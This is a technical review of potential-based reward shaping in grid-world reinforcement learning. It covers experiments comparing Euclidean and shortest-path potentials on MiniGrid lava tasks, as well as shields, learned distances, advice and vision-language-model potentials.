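Khabibullaev and Dandekar used two MiniGrid tasks on 9 × 9 maps. The outer walls leave a 7 × 7 interior, with the start and goal in opposite corners. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with one opening divides the map. In LavaCrossing, lava replaces this wall, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with a reward of 0. Each episode used a newly generated map.

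The agent saw only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 area around it and had no memory of earlier observations. It trained with PPO for 3 million steps per run, always with the same settings, and only the reward differed. The researchers compared:

- the task reward alone
- a Euclidean potential, −d/D
- a shortest-path potential, −b/B, where B is the value of b at the start
- the Euclidean potential with a deduction near lava
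- a one-sided progress bonus based on Euclidean distance
- the shortest-path potential plus 1

They ran the first three on both tasks with both views, and the others on some of these combinations, using ten random seeds each time, for 160 runs in total. They measured learning speed by the area under the success curve (AUC), which is the average success rate over training, from 0 to 1. Success means reaching the goal on maps kept out of training. Before the runs, the researchers registered which AUC comparisons they would test.

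The table gives the results for LavaCrossing. A run counts as never having learned if its final success rate was below 10%. Early deaths are the share of episodes in the first 500,000 training steps that ended in lava.

| View | Added reward | AUC | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | None | 0.56 | 76% | 1 of 10 | 22.5% |
| 7 × 7 | Euclidean potential | 0.45 | 61% | 3 of 10 | 53.3% |
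| 7 × 7 | Euclidean, deduction near lava | 0.47 | 64% | 1 of 10 | 56.3% |
| 7 × 7 | Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 93% | 0 of 10 | 28.9% |
| 7 × 7 | One-sided bonus | 0.00 | 0% | 10 of 10 | 7.7% |
| 5 × 5 | None | 0.44 | 71% | 2 of 10 | 18.7% |
| 5 × 5 | Euclidean potential | 0.45 | 71% | 1 of 10 | 58.2% |
| 5 × 5 | Shortest-path potential | 0.79 | 89% | 0 of 10 | 43.0% |

### Faster learning with the shortest path

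The shortest-path potential had a higher AUC than the Euclidean one, by 0.39 with the larger view (95% interval 0.18 to 0.60, p = 0.014) and 0.34 with the smaller one (0.15 to 0.54, p = 0.010). It also had a higher AUC than the unshaped reward, by 0.27 with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and 0.35 with the smaller one (p = 0.007). These comparisons were all registered, and the p-values are corrected for multiple testing. The larger-view result against the unshaped reward only just passed the usual threshold, so the smaller-view result, which comes from a separate set of runs, is better evidence. The Euclidean potential did not differ detectably from no shaping with either view.

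The unshaped agents' mistakes suggest why the shortest-path potential helped. In the first 50,000 steps with the larger view, 61% of their episodes ended in lava. After about 100,000 steps, most failures were timeouts. At the end of training, the agents died in 1.8% of episodes and ran out of time in 22.2%. In 88% of those timeouts, they had not crossed the lava line. They had learned to avoid lava but not to find the opening, and the shortest-path potential rewards each step along the path to it. Agents with this potential timed out before crossing in 6.1% of episodes, compared with 23.1% for agents with the Euclidean potential.

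### More deaths with the straight line

Early deaths were more common with both potentials than with the unshaped reward. The increase was larger with the Euclidean potential, at 31 percentage points with the larger view and 39 with the smaller (95% interval 30 to 48). With the shortest-path potential, it was 6 and 24 points, respectively. The researchers did not register the comparisons of deaths, so these results are exploratory. The 6-point increase could easily be chance, but the Euclidean increases are too large and too similar across the two views to dismiss.

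With the smaller view, the Euclidean agents died three times as often early on as the unshaped agents. This difference wasn't visible in the learning curves, since the two groups had almost the same AUC and the same final success rate.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted that the reward for stepping into lava would cause more early deaths. That reward alone does not explain why the Euclidean potential was worse, because the shortest-path potential often gives a larger reward for the same step. At (3,4) in the example grid, the agent is beside the lava and three cells above the row with the gap.

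| Step from (3,4) | Euclidean potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|
| Right, into lava | +0.59 | +1.08 |
| Down, towards the gap | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Up, away from the gap | +0.07 | −0.07 |

A likelier explanation is the time agents spend beside the lava. As on the walled grid, the Euclidean potential draws the agent up column 3, where a step to the right is now fatal in six of the seven cells. The shortest-path potential leads it back down to the gap. Separating this effect from the reward for dying would require repeating the LavaCrossing runs with a positive potential.

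The share of episodes also understates the difference in the number of deaths if fatal episodes are short, because more of them fit into 500,000 steps. But those steps are only the first sixth of training, and an agent that learns faster may make up for some early deaths by dying less often later.

### Why a deduction near lava did not help

The most obvious correction is to lower the potential of cells next to lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar lowered it by 1/D, about 0.12, which is the most that one safe step can reduce the scaled distance. The change did not detectably affect the AUC (+0.02, p = 1.0), and early deaths were about as common as before.

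The formula for F shows why little should change. The agent loses about 0.12 when it steps next to the lava and gets it back when it leaves. Stepping into the lava also counts as leaving, so at (3,4) the deduction raises the reward for the fatal step from 0.59 to 0.71. The deduction also penalizes the agent for using the only way through, because the opening has lava beside it.

A potential cannot penalise the fatal step specifically, because it has to be zero in the lava, but the designer can put a penalty in the task reward. The penalty would have to exceed 0.59 with the plain Euclidean potential, or 1.08 with the shortest-path potential, to make the immediate reward at (3,4) negative.

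### A bonus that prevented learning

None of the 20 runs with the one-sided bonus learned either task. Their early death rate on LavaCrossing was the lowest of all, but only because the agents walked in loops until time ran out.

Here shaping changed the optimal policy as well as the learning. In MiniGrid the agent has to turn before it can walk back, so pacing between two cells takes six actions: a step, two turns, a step and two turns. In the goal's row, one round earns 1/D ≈ 0.118, and pacing forever is worth

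0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0

An agent beside the goal earns at most about 1.1 for finishing. In the experiments, agents earned 11.0 to 11.5 in bonuses in episodes that timed out, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 in shaping reward under the Euclidean potential. Pacing between two cells for 324 steps would earn only about 6.4, so the agents probably walked longer laps and spent less of their time turning.

### Agents that looped without a reason to

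On SimpleCrossing, where nothing can kill the agent, agents with the larger view already did well without shaping (AUC 0.89), and neither potential changed that much. With the smaller view, shaping lowered the AUC from 0.94 to 0.82 with the Euclidean potential and to 0.65 with the shortest-path potential. Only the Euclidean drop was significant after correction (p = 0.002). The shortest-path drop was not (p = 0.22) because the runs varied too much. Seven agents reached success rates of 94% to 100%, while three never learned.

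Those three walked in loops, and almost all their training episodes timed out. Their total undiscounted reward was higher when an episode timed out (2.51 to 2.77) than when they reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). The likely cause was the per-step bonus that comes with a negative potential.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar then added 1 to the potential, which turns the bonus into a penalty. Episodes that timed out now received −0.61 to −0.85 in shaping reward, less than the −0.10 to −0.16 for episodes that reached the goal. Two of the ten runs still never learned, and the agents looped about as often as before. After 500,000 steps, five runs had a training success rate below 5%, compared with three for the unshifted potential, which is consistent with the large penalty for entering the goal. The AUC was 0.61, well below that of the unshaped agents.

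The cause of the loops is unknown. The critic may be unable to learn V − Φ from such a small view. The program also rescaled rewards during training, and Bahrpeyma notes that this can change the weight of the shaping term relative to the task reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested neither explanation, and they planned the shifted runs only after seeing the first failures. A registered test of whether shaping helps more with a smaller view, based on the number of steps from the line to the goal, found no difference.

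The study is a preprint that used two small tasks and one set of PPO settings, which the researchers did not tune for each reward. The settings included no entropy bonus, so an agent that had begun to loop explored only through its policy's own randomness. Other settings could change how often runs fail, and perhaps how often agents die. The direction of the main result is less likely to depend on the settings, because the shortest-path potential beat the Euclidean one by a similar margin with both views.

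### Blocking the fatal step

An agent that knows nothing about lava has to step into it at least once to learn that it is dangerous. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes more generally that any method needs further assumptions to explore an unknown environment without breaking safety constraints. For example, a shield, which is a filter that blocks unsafe actions before the agent takes them, assumes that somebody knows in advance which moves are possible.

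*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested shields in six grid tasks where the agent could not fully observe its surroundings. In one, a rover has to cross a map without hitting an obstacle or running out of fuel. In another, the agent has to get through a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started. The shield tracks every state the agent might be in. It allows an action only if, from every state that could follow, some policy is still certain to avoid disaster and eventually reach the goal. This requires a model of which moves can happen, but not their probabilities or rewards. Computing the shields took between 2 seconds and 3 minutes.

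Agents trained with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, broke the safety rules in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes without a shield and in none with one. Shielded agents also usually learned faster because fewer of their episodes ended early. In the maze, an unshielded agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reached the goal after about 47.

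Carr and colleagues also trained agents with an added reward based on distance, which in most tasks was the distance to the target. These agents learned faster at first, but some performed worse in the end. Without a shield, the distance reward seemed to encourage risky exploration. The evidence for this is weaker than the deaths in LavaCrossing, because the researchers inferred it from returns and did not describe the rewards as potential-based. The shield improved results with or without the distance reward, and by more than the distance reward did.

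A shield would also remove the problem with negative potentials. An agent that cannot step into lava never collects the reward for doing so, and the potential only affects its choice among safe moves. Shaping may still be useful, since a shield does not lead the agent to the goal. In a task where the agent had to escape a faster robot, a random agent reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without a shield and only 8% with one.

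Shields can make an agent too cautious. The shielded rover turned back to recharge whenever it risked being stranded, and when episodes were very short it did worse than an unshielded rover that took the risk. Agents may also come to depend on the shield. When Carr and colleagues switched it off abruptly after 1,000 episodes, violations rose to 1,867 during training and 502 afterwards, compared with 27 and 5 when they phased it out.

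## What can be used when the straight-line distance is wrong?

A designer with a map can replace the straight-line distance with the shortest-path distance, which takes one quick search per goal. Without a full map, the designer can base the shaping potential on a rough plan, the agent's experience or a model that compares images. Each of these can be wrong in places, but with exact potential-based shaping, such errors can slow learning without changing the optimal policy. This guarantee does not cover the other forms of shaping that several published methods use.

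| What the designer needs | Source of the guidance | Does the optimal policy stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| A full map | Shortest-path distance | Yes |
| A simplified map | Cost of the best plan on that map | Yes, if terminal potentials are zero |
| A record of moves | Learned distance | Not guaranteed |
| Some episodes that reached the goal | Predicted reward | Yes, once the shaping has faded |
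| Nothing extra | The agent's own value estimates | Proven only for small weights |
| Advice about actions | Learned value of the advice | Yes, once the advice has faded |
| Images and a description of the goal | A model's comparisons of images | Yes |
| Simulator data | Maps of proximity and danger | No, by design |

### Searching the map

Breadth-first search uses a queue to number the cells outwards from the goal. It takes the cell at the front of the queue, gives each unnumbered free neighbour a number one higher than that cell's, and adds the neighbour to the back. It repeats this until the queue is empty.

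Cells leave the queue in order of distance, so the number each cell receives is its shortest-path distance. Each cell enters the queue once and has at most four neighbours to check, so the running time is proportional to the number of cells. The walled 7 × 7 grid has 43 free cells and needs at most 172 checks, while a map of 1,000 × 1,000 cells needs at most 4 million. If some moves work in only one direction, such as a drop off a ledge, the search has to follow them backwards, from each cell to the cells that lead into it.

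The designer then has to turn the distance b into a potential. With γ = 0.99, one choice is Φ = 1.02⁻ᵇ, with Φ = 0 in terminal states. At (3,7), behind the wall, moving down earns +0.007 and pushing against the wall earns −0.007. Stepping back up from (3,6) earns −0.022, and entering the goal earns +0.02 in total. If there were lava, stepping into it from any cell would earn a negative reward. An agent whose Q-table starts at zero therefore gets a reward with the right sign for every kind of step.

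A search over positions is not always enough. In MiniGrid the agent also has to turn, so the search has to cover directions too to count actions exactly. Movable objects are a bigger problem because the search has to cover their positions as well. On an open 7 × 7 grid, an agent and one box can occupy 2,352 combinations of cells, but an agent and ten identical boxes can occupy about 320 billion.

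An inaccurate map can mislead the agent in the same way as straight-line distance. If the map shows a gap that is actually closed, the potential leads the agent there, and the agent has to learn its way out.

### Counting risk as extra moves

With Dijkstra's algorithm, a designer can count a risky cell as several moves. The right number follows from the task reward. Suppose the goal is worth 1, death is worth 0, and entering a cell kills the agent with probability p. The risk multiplies the expected return by 1 − p, while each extra move multiplies it by γ. The risk therefore costs as much as k extra moves, where

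k = ln(1 − p)/ln γ

With γ = 0.99, a 1% risk counts as one extra move and a 10% risk as about 10.5.

In the two-route grid with these rewards, no step cost and a 10% risk at (3,1), the direct route has a length of 14.5 and the detour has a length of 8. A first step along the direct route raises the distance from 8 to 9, because the best plan from (2,1) is to turn back. Without the extra length from the risk, the same step would lower the distance from 4 to 3.

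A potential of γᵇ⁻¹ equals the optimal value of each cell. With this potential, an agent at (2,1) that steps onto the weak floor earns +0.06 in shaping reward if it survives and −0.92 if it dies. The average is negative, but nine first attempts out of ten look like progress. This shaping can steer the agent's early exploration, but only a hazard penalty or a constraint can make the agent safer in the end than the task reward requires.

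Dijkstra's algorithm also requires that an agent that survives a move always reaches the intended cell. If the agent can slip into several cells, the designer needs a method such as value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation to every cell repeatedly until the values stop changing.

### Planning on a simplified map

When the full set of states is too large to search, a designer can search a simplified version. *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control* (Jewett and Saisubramanian, 2025) tested this in CocoGrid, a version of MiniGrid where the agent moves continuously and can drag objects with a magnet. A person describes each task as a small set of abstract states and moves, and writes a rule that maps each real state to an abstract one. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the plan whose moves have the lowest total weight, and the potential is minus that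 total. The policy also receives the next abstract state in the plan as a subgoal.

The researchers compared two abstractions. One divided the arena into grid cells, and the other recorded only the rooms, the doors and which objects were near each other. With the grid, the method reached high success rates in fewer steps than the four alternatives they tested. The room version also solved DoorKey, but it did poorly in a U-shaped maze and in LavaCrossing. Each of those maps counts as a single room, so the potential hardly changed as the agent moved.

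Shaping without subgoals worked as well as the full method in the U-shaped maze and almost as well in DoorKey, but it performed poorly when lava or objects appeared in new places each episode. Another method used subgoals from the same planner without distance shaping, and it failed in LavaCrossing even with a single line of lava. The plan therefore helped most when the agent used it for both subgoals and shaping.

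The planner also helped in unfamiliar layouts, because it could make a new plan for each one. After training on simpler mazes, including some with one wall to cross, the agent solved over 90% of mazes with two or three walls.

A simplified map can fail by merging situations that need different plans. A door in CocoGrid is thinner than a grid cell, so one cell could include both sides of a locked door. The planner might then choose a subgoal the agent cannot reach. Jewett and Saisubramanian avoided this by assigning the space on each side of the door to the neighbouring cell.

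The potential is also constant within each cell. Suppose each cell adds 1 to the plan's cost and γ is 0.99. An agent 12 cells from the goal earns +0.12 for each step that stays within its cell and +1.11 for the step into the next one. The +0.12 is the per-step bonus that comes with any negative potential, and a continuous agent may collect it many times per cell.

Jewett and Saisubramanian prove that the method preserves the optimal policy if the learning algorithm converges to an optimal policy. However, the published algorithm takes every potential from the plan, so a designer who uses it in an environment with lava has to check that the potential in the lava is zero.

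### Learning a distance from moves

An agent can learn which places are close together from a record of its moves, before it has received any reward. The record forms a graph with a node for each state and a link for each move. The Laplacian representation uses this graph to give each state coordinates from the eigenvectors v₂, v₃, … of the matrix L = D − A, where A marks which states are linked and D counts the links at each state. It leaves out the first eigenvector because that has the same value at every state.

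Researchers had used the straight-line distance between these coordinates for shaping. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this distance sometimes increases as the agent approaches the goal. An extreme case shows the problem. If the representation uses all the eigenvectors, any two different states are exactly √2 apart, so the distance contains no information. Their correction divides each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue λ:

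φ(s) = (v₂(s)/√λ₂, v₃(s)/√λ₃, …)

With all the eigenvectors, the squared distance is now proportional to the commute time, the average number of random moves needed to go from one state to another and back. In a corridor of five cells, the commute time is 32 moves between the two ends and 16 between one end and the middle, so it is proportional to path length.

In other layouts, the commute time can rank cells differently from the shortest path. Suppose the goal is on a ring of eight cells, and a dead-end corridor starts at the goal. The cell on the opposite side of the ring is four moves from the goal, and the third cell of the corridor is three moves away. But the corridor cell's commute time is 1.5 times as long, because there are two routes to the goal around the ring and only one along the corridor. The learned distance is also the same in both directions, so it cannot represent a one-way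 move.

Wang and colleagues tested the method in two grid environments and two continuous ones, with several goals in each and ten runs per goal. The agent's reward was the average of the task reward (−1 for every step that did not reach the goal) and the negative of the learned distance. The corrected distance outperformed Euclidean distance, no shaping and the uncorrected distance by a large margin, and it took fewer than half as many steps as the uncorrected distance to reach the same performance. Coordinates that a neural network learned from recorded moves worked as well as coordinates calculated from the true layout.

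This reward is a per-step penalty, so it may change the optimal policy. A designer could prevent that by using the negative squared distance as a potential instead. The method would still need moves from all over the map, since the network has no reliable coordinates for rooms the agent has never entered.

### Predicting the reward

A network can also learn to predict how soon a reward will follow. Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, recorded 10,000 random moves in a MiniGrid map with two rooms. One version of their network learned to predict the immediate reward, and another learned to predict a discounted reward up to 64 steps ahead. The network saw the agent's current view and an image of the goal. Its prediction f(s) then served as a potential whose strength decreased over H episodes:

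F = [γf(s') − f(s)] × (H − I)/H

Here I is the number of episodes so far. The formula does not set the potential to zero in terminal states, so it can change the optimal policy at first. Once I reaches H, only the task reward remains.

The researchers trained agents with two policy-gradient methods, PPO and ACKTR, using ten runs per setting. All the comparisons below are between agents trained with and without shaping that received their observations in the same compressed form.

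| Map | Effect of shaping with ACKTR | Effect of shaping with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | Harmful with immediate rewards, no clear benefit with discounted ones | The fastest agent had no shaping |
| Small room with lava | Slower learning | Highest final average with discounted rewards |
| Four rooms, random start and goal | Shortest episodes with immediate rewards | Shortest episodes with immediate rewards |

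Hlynsson and Wiskott suggest that shaping was unnecessary in the small lava room, which has few states, and more useful in the large map. The network's training data also came only from the two-room map, which has no lava.

The two predictions failed in different ways. The network for immediate rewards gave a useful signal once the goal came into view, at most six cells ahead, but little guidance before that. The network for discounted rewards also gave high values to a corner of the wrong room, which may have drawn agents there. Both networks need examples of success, so they have little to learn from if random moves almost never reach the goal.

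### Using the agent's own estimates

Ng and colleagues' ideal potential is the optimal value V*, which the agent does not know. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, replaced it with the agent's current estimate, multiplied by a weight η:

Φ(s) = η max Q(s, a)

This requires no extra data and, in a typical program, changing only one line of code. But if the Q-table starts at zero, the potential is zero everywhere until the agent receives a reward, so it cannot help the agent find the goal for the first time.

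The method does strengthen later updates. On the open 7 × 7 grid with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a second success along the same route raises the entry for the next-to-last move to 0.0297 with η = 2, compared with 0.0099 in ordinary Q-learning. Nonzero values still spread back only one cell per successful episode.

Adamczyk and colleagues prove that repeated full updates of the table converge if

−1 < η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

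The final Q-values are then Q*(s, a) − ηV*(s)/(1 + η), where Q* and V* are the optimal values without shaping, so the best action in each state stays the same. With γ = 0.99, however, the upper limit for η is only 0.005.

Above the limit, the values may swing more and more widely. For example, if a cell's only move leads into the goal and η = 2, a full update replaces the entry Q with 1 − 2Q, so the entry goes from 0 to 1, −1, 3 and −5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the entry instead settles at 1/3. The proven range therefore guarantees convergence, but values can also converge outside it.

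In experiments on 40 Atari games, the researchers tried six weights from 0.5 to 10, with five runs for each game and weight. A weight of about 2 gave the best overall score, and larger ones did worse. When comparing each game with unshaped training, they used the best of the six weights for that game. This favours the shaped agents, because with only five runs per weight, a weight can score best by luck. The weights in these tests were also far above the proven limit for γ = 0.99.

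### Advice that fades

Sometimes a designer can say which moves are good but not how good each state is. In an open grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, a simple piece of advice is to move right or down. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed turning such advice into a potential automatically. A learner estimates Φ(s, a), the discounted sum of future advice rewards with the sign reversed. The agent then receives the shaping term

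F = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a)

Once the estimates have converged, this term equals the advice reward on average. The agent therefore receives the raw advice as an extra reward. As with any potential that depends on actions, it has to add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues believed that this was unnecessary if Φ started at zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* shows that they were wrong, because the agent has to add the current potential, which is no longer zero.

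The researchers demonstrated the flaw on a 2 × 2 grid with a goal reward of 1 and γ = 0.3. Bad advice gave the agent a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. An agent next to the goal could repeatedly step away and come back for a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 1.10, more than the 1 it would get for entering the goal. Agents trained with the original method did not find the optimal policy, even with more exploration.

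Adding the current potential fixed this problem, but with good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent without advice. Rewards for good moves make their potentials increasingly negative. Adding the latest potential therefore subtracts more than the earlier shaping rewards added, which discourages the moves that the advice recommends.

The researchers' alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the advice, and picks the action with the highest value of

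Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Φ has a reversed sign, so subtracting it favours the advised moves. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on, the advice affects the agent only through the Q-values it has already learned.

On the 2 × 2 grid, PIES found the optimal policy despite the bad advice. Good advice made learning slightly faster, but the task was so small that an agent without advice also learned it in a few episodes. The gain was clearer on a 20 × 20 grid, where the advice was to move right or down. Averaged over 50 runs, PIES learned faster there than both the unadvised agent and the corrected method. The researchers did not test bad advice on the larger grid.

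The designer also has to choose C, which sets how long the advice lasts. On the 2 × 2 grid, the best C was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, so the designer needs some idea of how good the advice is. Suppose an agent at (3,7) in the walled 7 × 7 grid is advised to move right or up, and the advice also rewards pushing against the wall. With γ = 0.99, the correct Q-value for moving down is only 0.009 higher than for pushing, but the advice at full weight makes pushing worth 1 more than moving down. If C is 100, the smallest nonzero weight is 0.01, which is still enough to keep the agent pushing. Apart from random moves, it would stay in the pocket until the weight reached zero.

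### Asking a model to compare images

Müller and Kudenko obtained a potential from a vision-language model. During training, they repeatedly gave the model two images of a robot's workspace and a short description of the goal, and asked which image was closer to the goal. They trained a second network on the answers and used its score as the potential. The shaping term kept the exact form, with a potential of zero in terminal states. When the potential changed, the program recalculated the shaping rewards of all stored steps.

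The experiments used two small open-weight models, Ovis2 with 16 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL with 8 billion. The seven tasks included opening a drawer, pressing a button and opening a microwave door. The researchers checked 10,000 answers per task against the true distances between the gripper, the object and its target, and accuracy ranged from 47.7% for the drawer to 75.3% for the microwave. Always choosing the first image would have been right 49.5% of the time. In its four tasks, Ovis2 chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever order the images were in.

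Even so, the potential sped up learning in all seven tasks compared with the sparse reward, though only slightly in the two tasks with near-chance accuracy. In the button task, where the answers were 59.4% accurate, the potential also led to faster learning than a hand-written reward. Adding the learned score directly to the reward was less reliable and could lead to worse final policies. Each result comes from five runs.

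In another test, with 20 runs per setting, the researchers replaced the model with correct answers and reversed a fixed share of them. Learning became more efficient when at least 60% of the answers were correct. When most were wrong, agents tended to start more slowly than with the sparse reward. They still learned the task, even with every answer wrong, as expected from policy invariance. The method still depends on what the camera captures, and a single image may not show whether the gripper is touching a handle.

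### Maps of proximity and danger

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AtlasVA*, trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to act as an agent, using two maps that changed during training. The proximity map began with breadth-first distances to the target and gradually shifted towards the cells that successful episodes had visited. The danger map began with features such as corners where a box would get stuck, and gradually shifted towards the cells where failed episodes had ended. The agent received both maps as images, and PPO used them to calculate the shaping reward:

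F = λ₁[P(s') − P(s)] − λ₂D(s')

P is proximity, D is danger, and both weights were 0.05 in the grid tasks. The proximity term leaves out γ and does not set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. With no discounting and a fixed map, it adds at most 0.05 to an episode's return, compared with a reward of 1 for success. The researchers added the danger term, a per-step penalty, to change the optimal policy so that the agent would avoid risky shortcuts.

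The table gives success rates for the untrained model, for VAGEN, an earlier method for training such agents, and for AtlasVA.

| Task | Untrained model | VAGEN | AtlasVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, pushing boxes to targets | 14% | 61% | 79% |
| FrozenLake, crossing a grid with holes | 14% | 71% | 83% |
| Navigation in 3D rooms | 24% | 79% | 86% |
| Five robot-arm tasks | 0% | 50–100% | 100% |

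Removing the shaping reward lowered success on all the benchmarks. The researchers did not remove the proximity and danger terms separately, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

The maps may also become less useful as they change. If every episode has the same start and goal, each direct successful route visits both exactly once, so the visit counts give them the same proximity. The counts then show the route but not which direction along it leads to the goal. Wang and colleagues state that a step closer to the target always earns a positive reward, but this is true only while the breadth-first distances dominate the map. Also, if an episode times out, its last cell counts as dangerous even if nothing there can harm the agent.

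The training program needs the simulator's exact positions and layout. The researchers say they used this information only during training, but they also calculated new breadth-first maps for the test layouts, which required knowing those layouts. A robot in an unfamiliar building would have to build such a map first.
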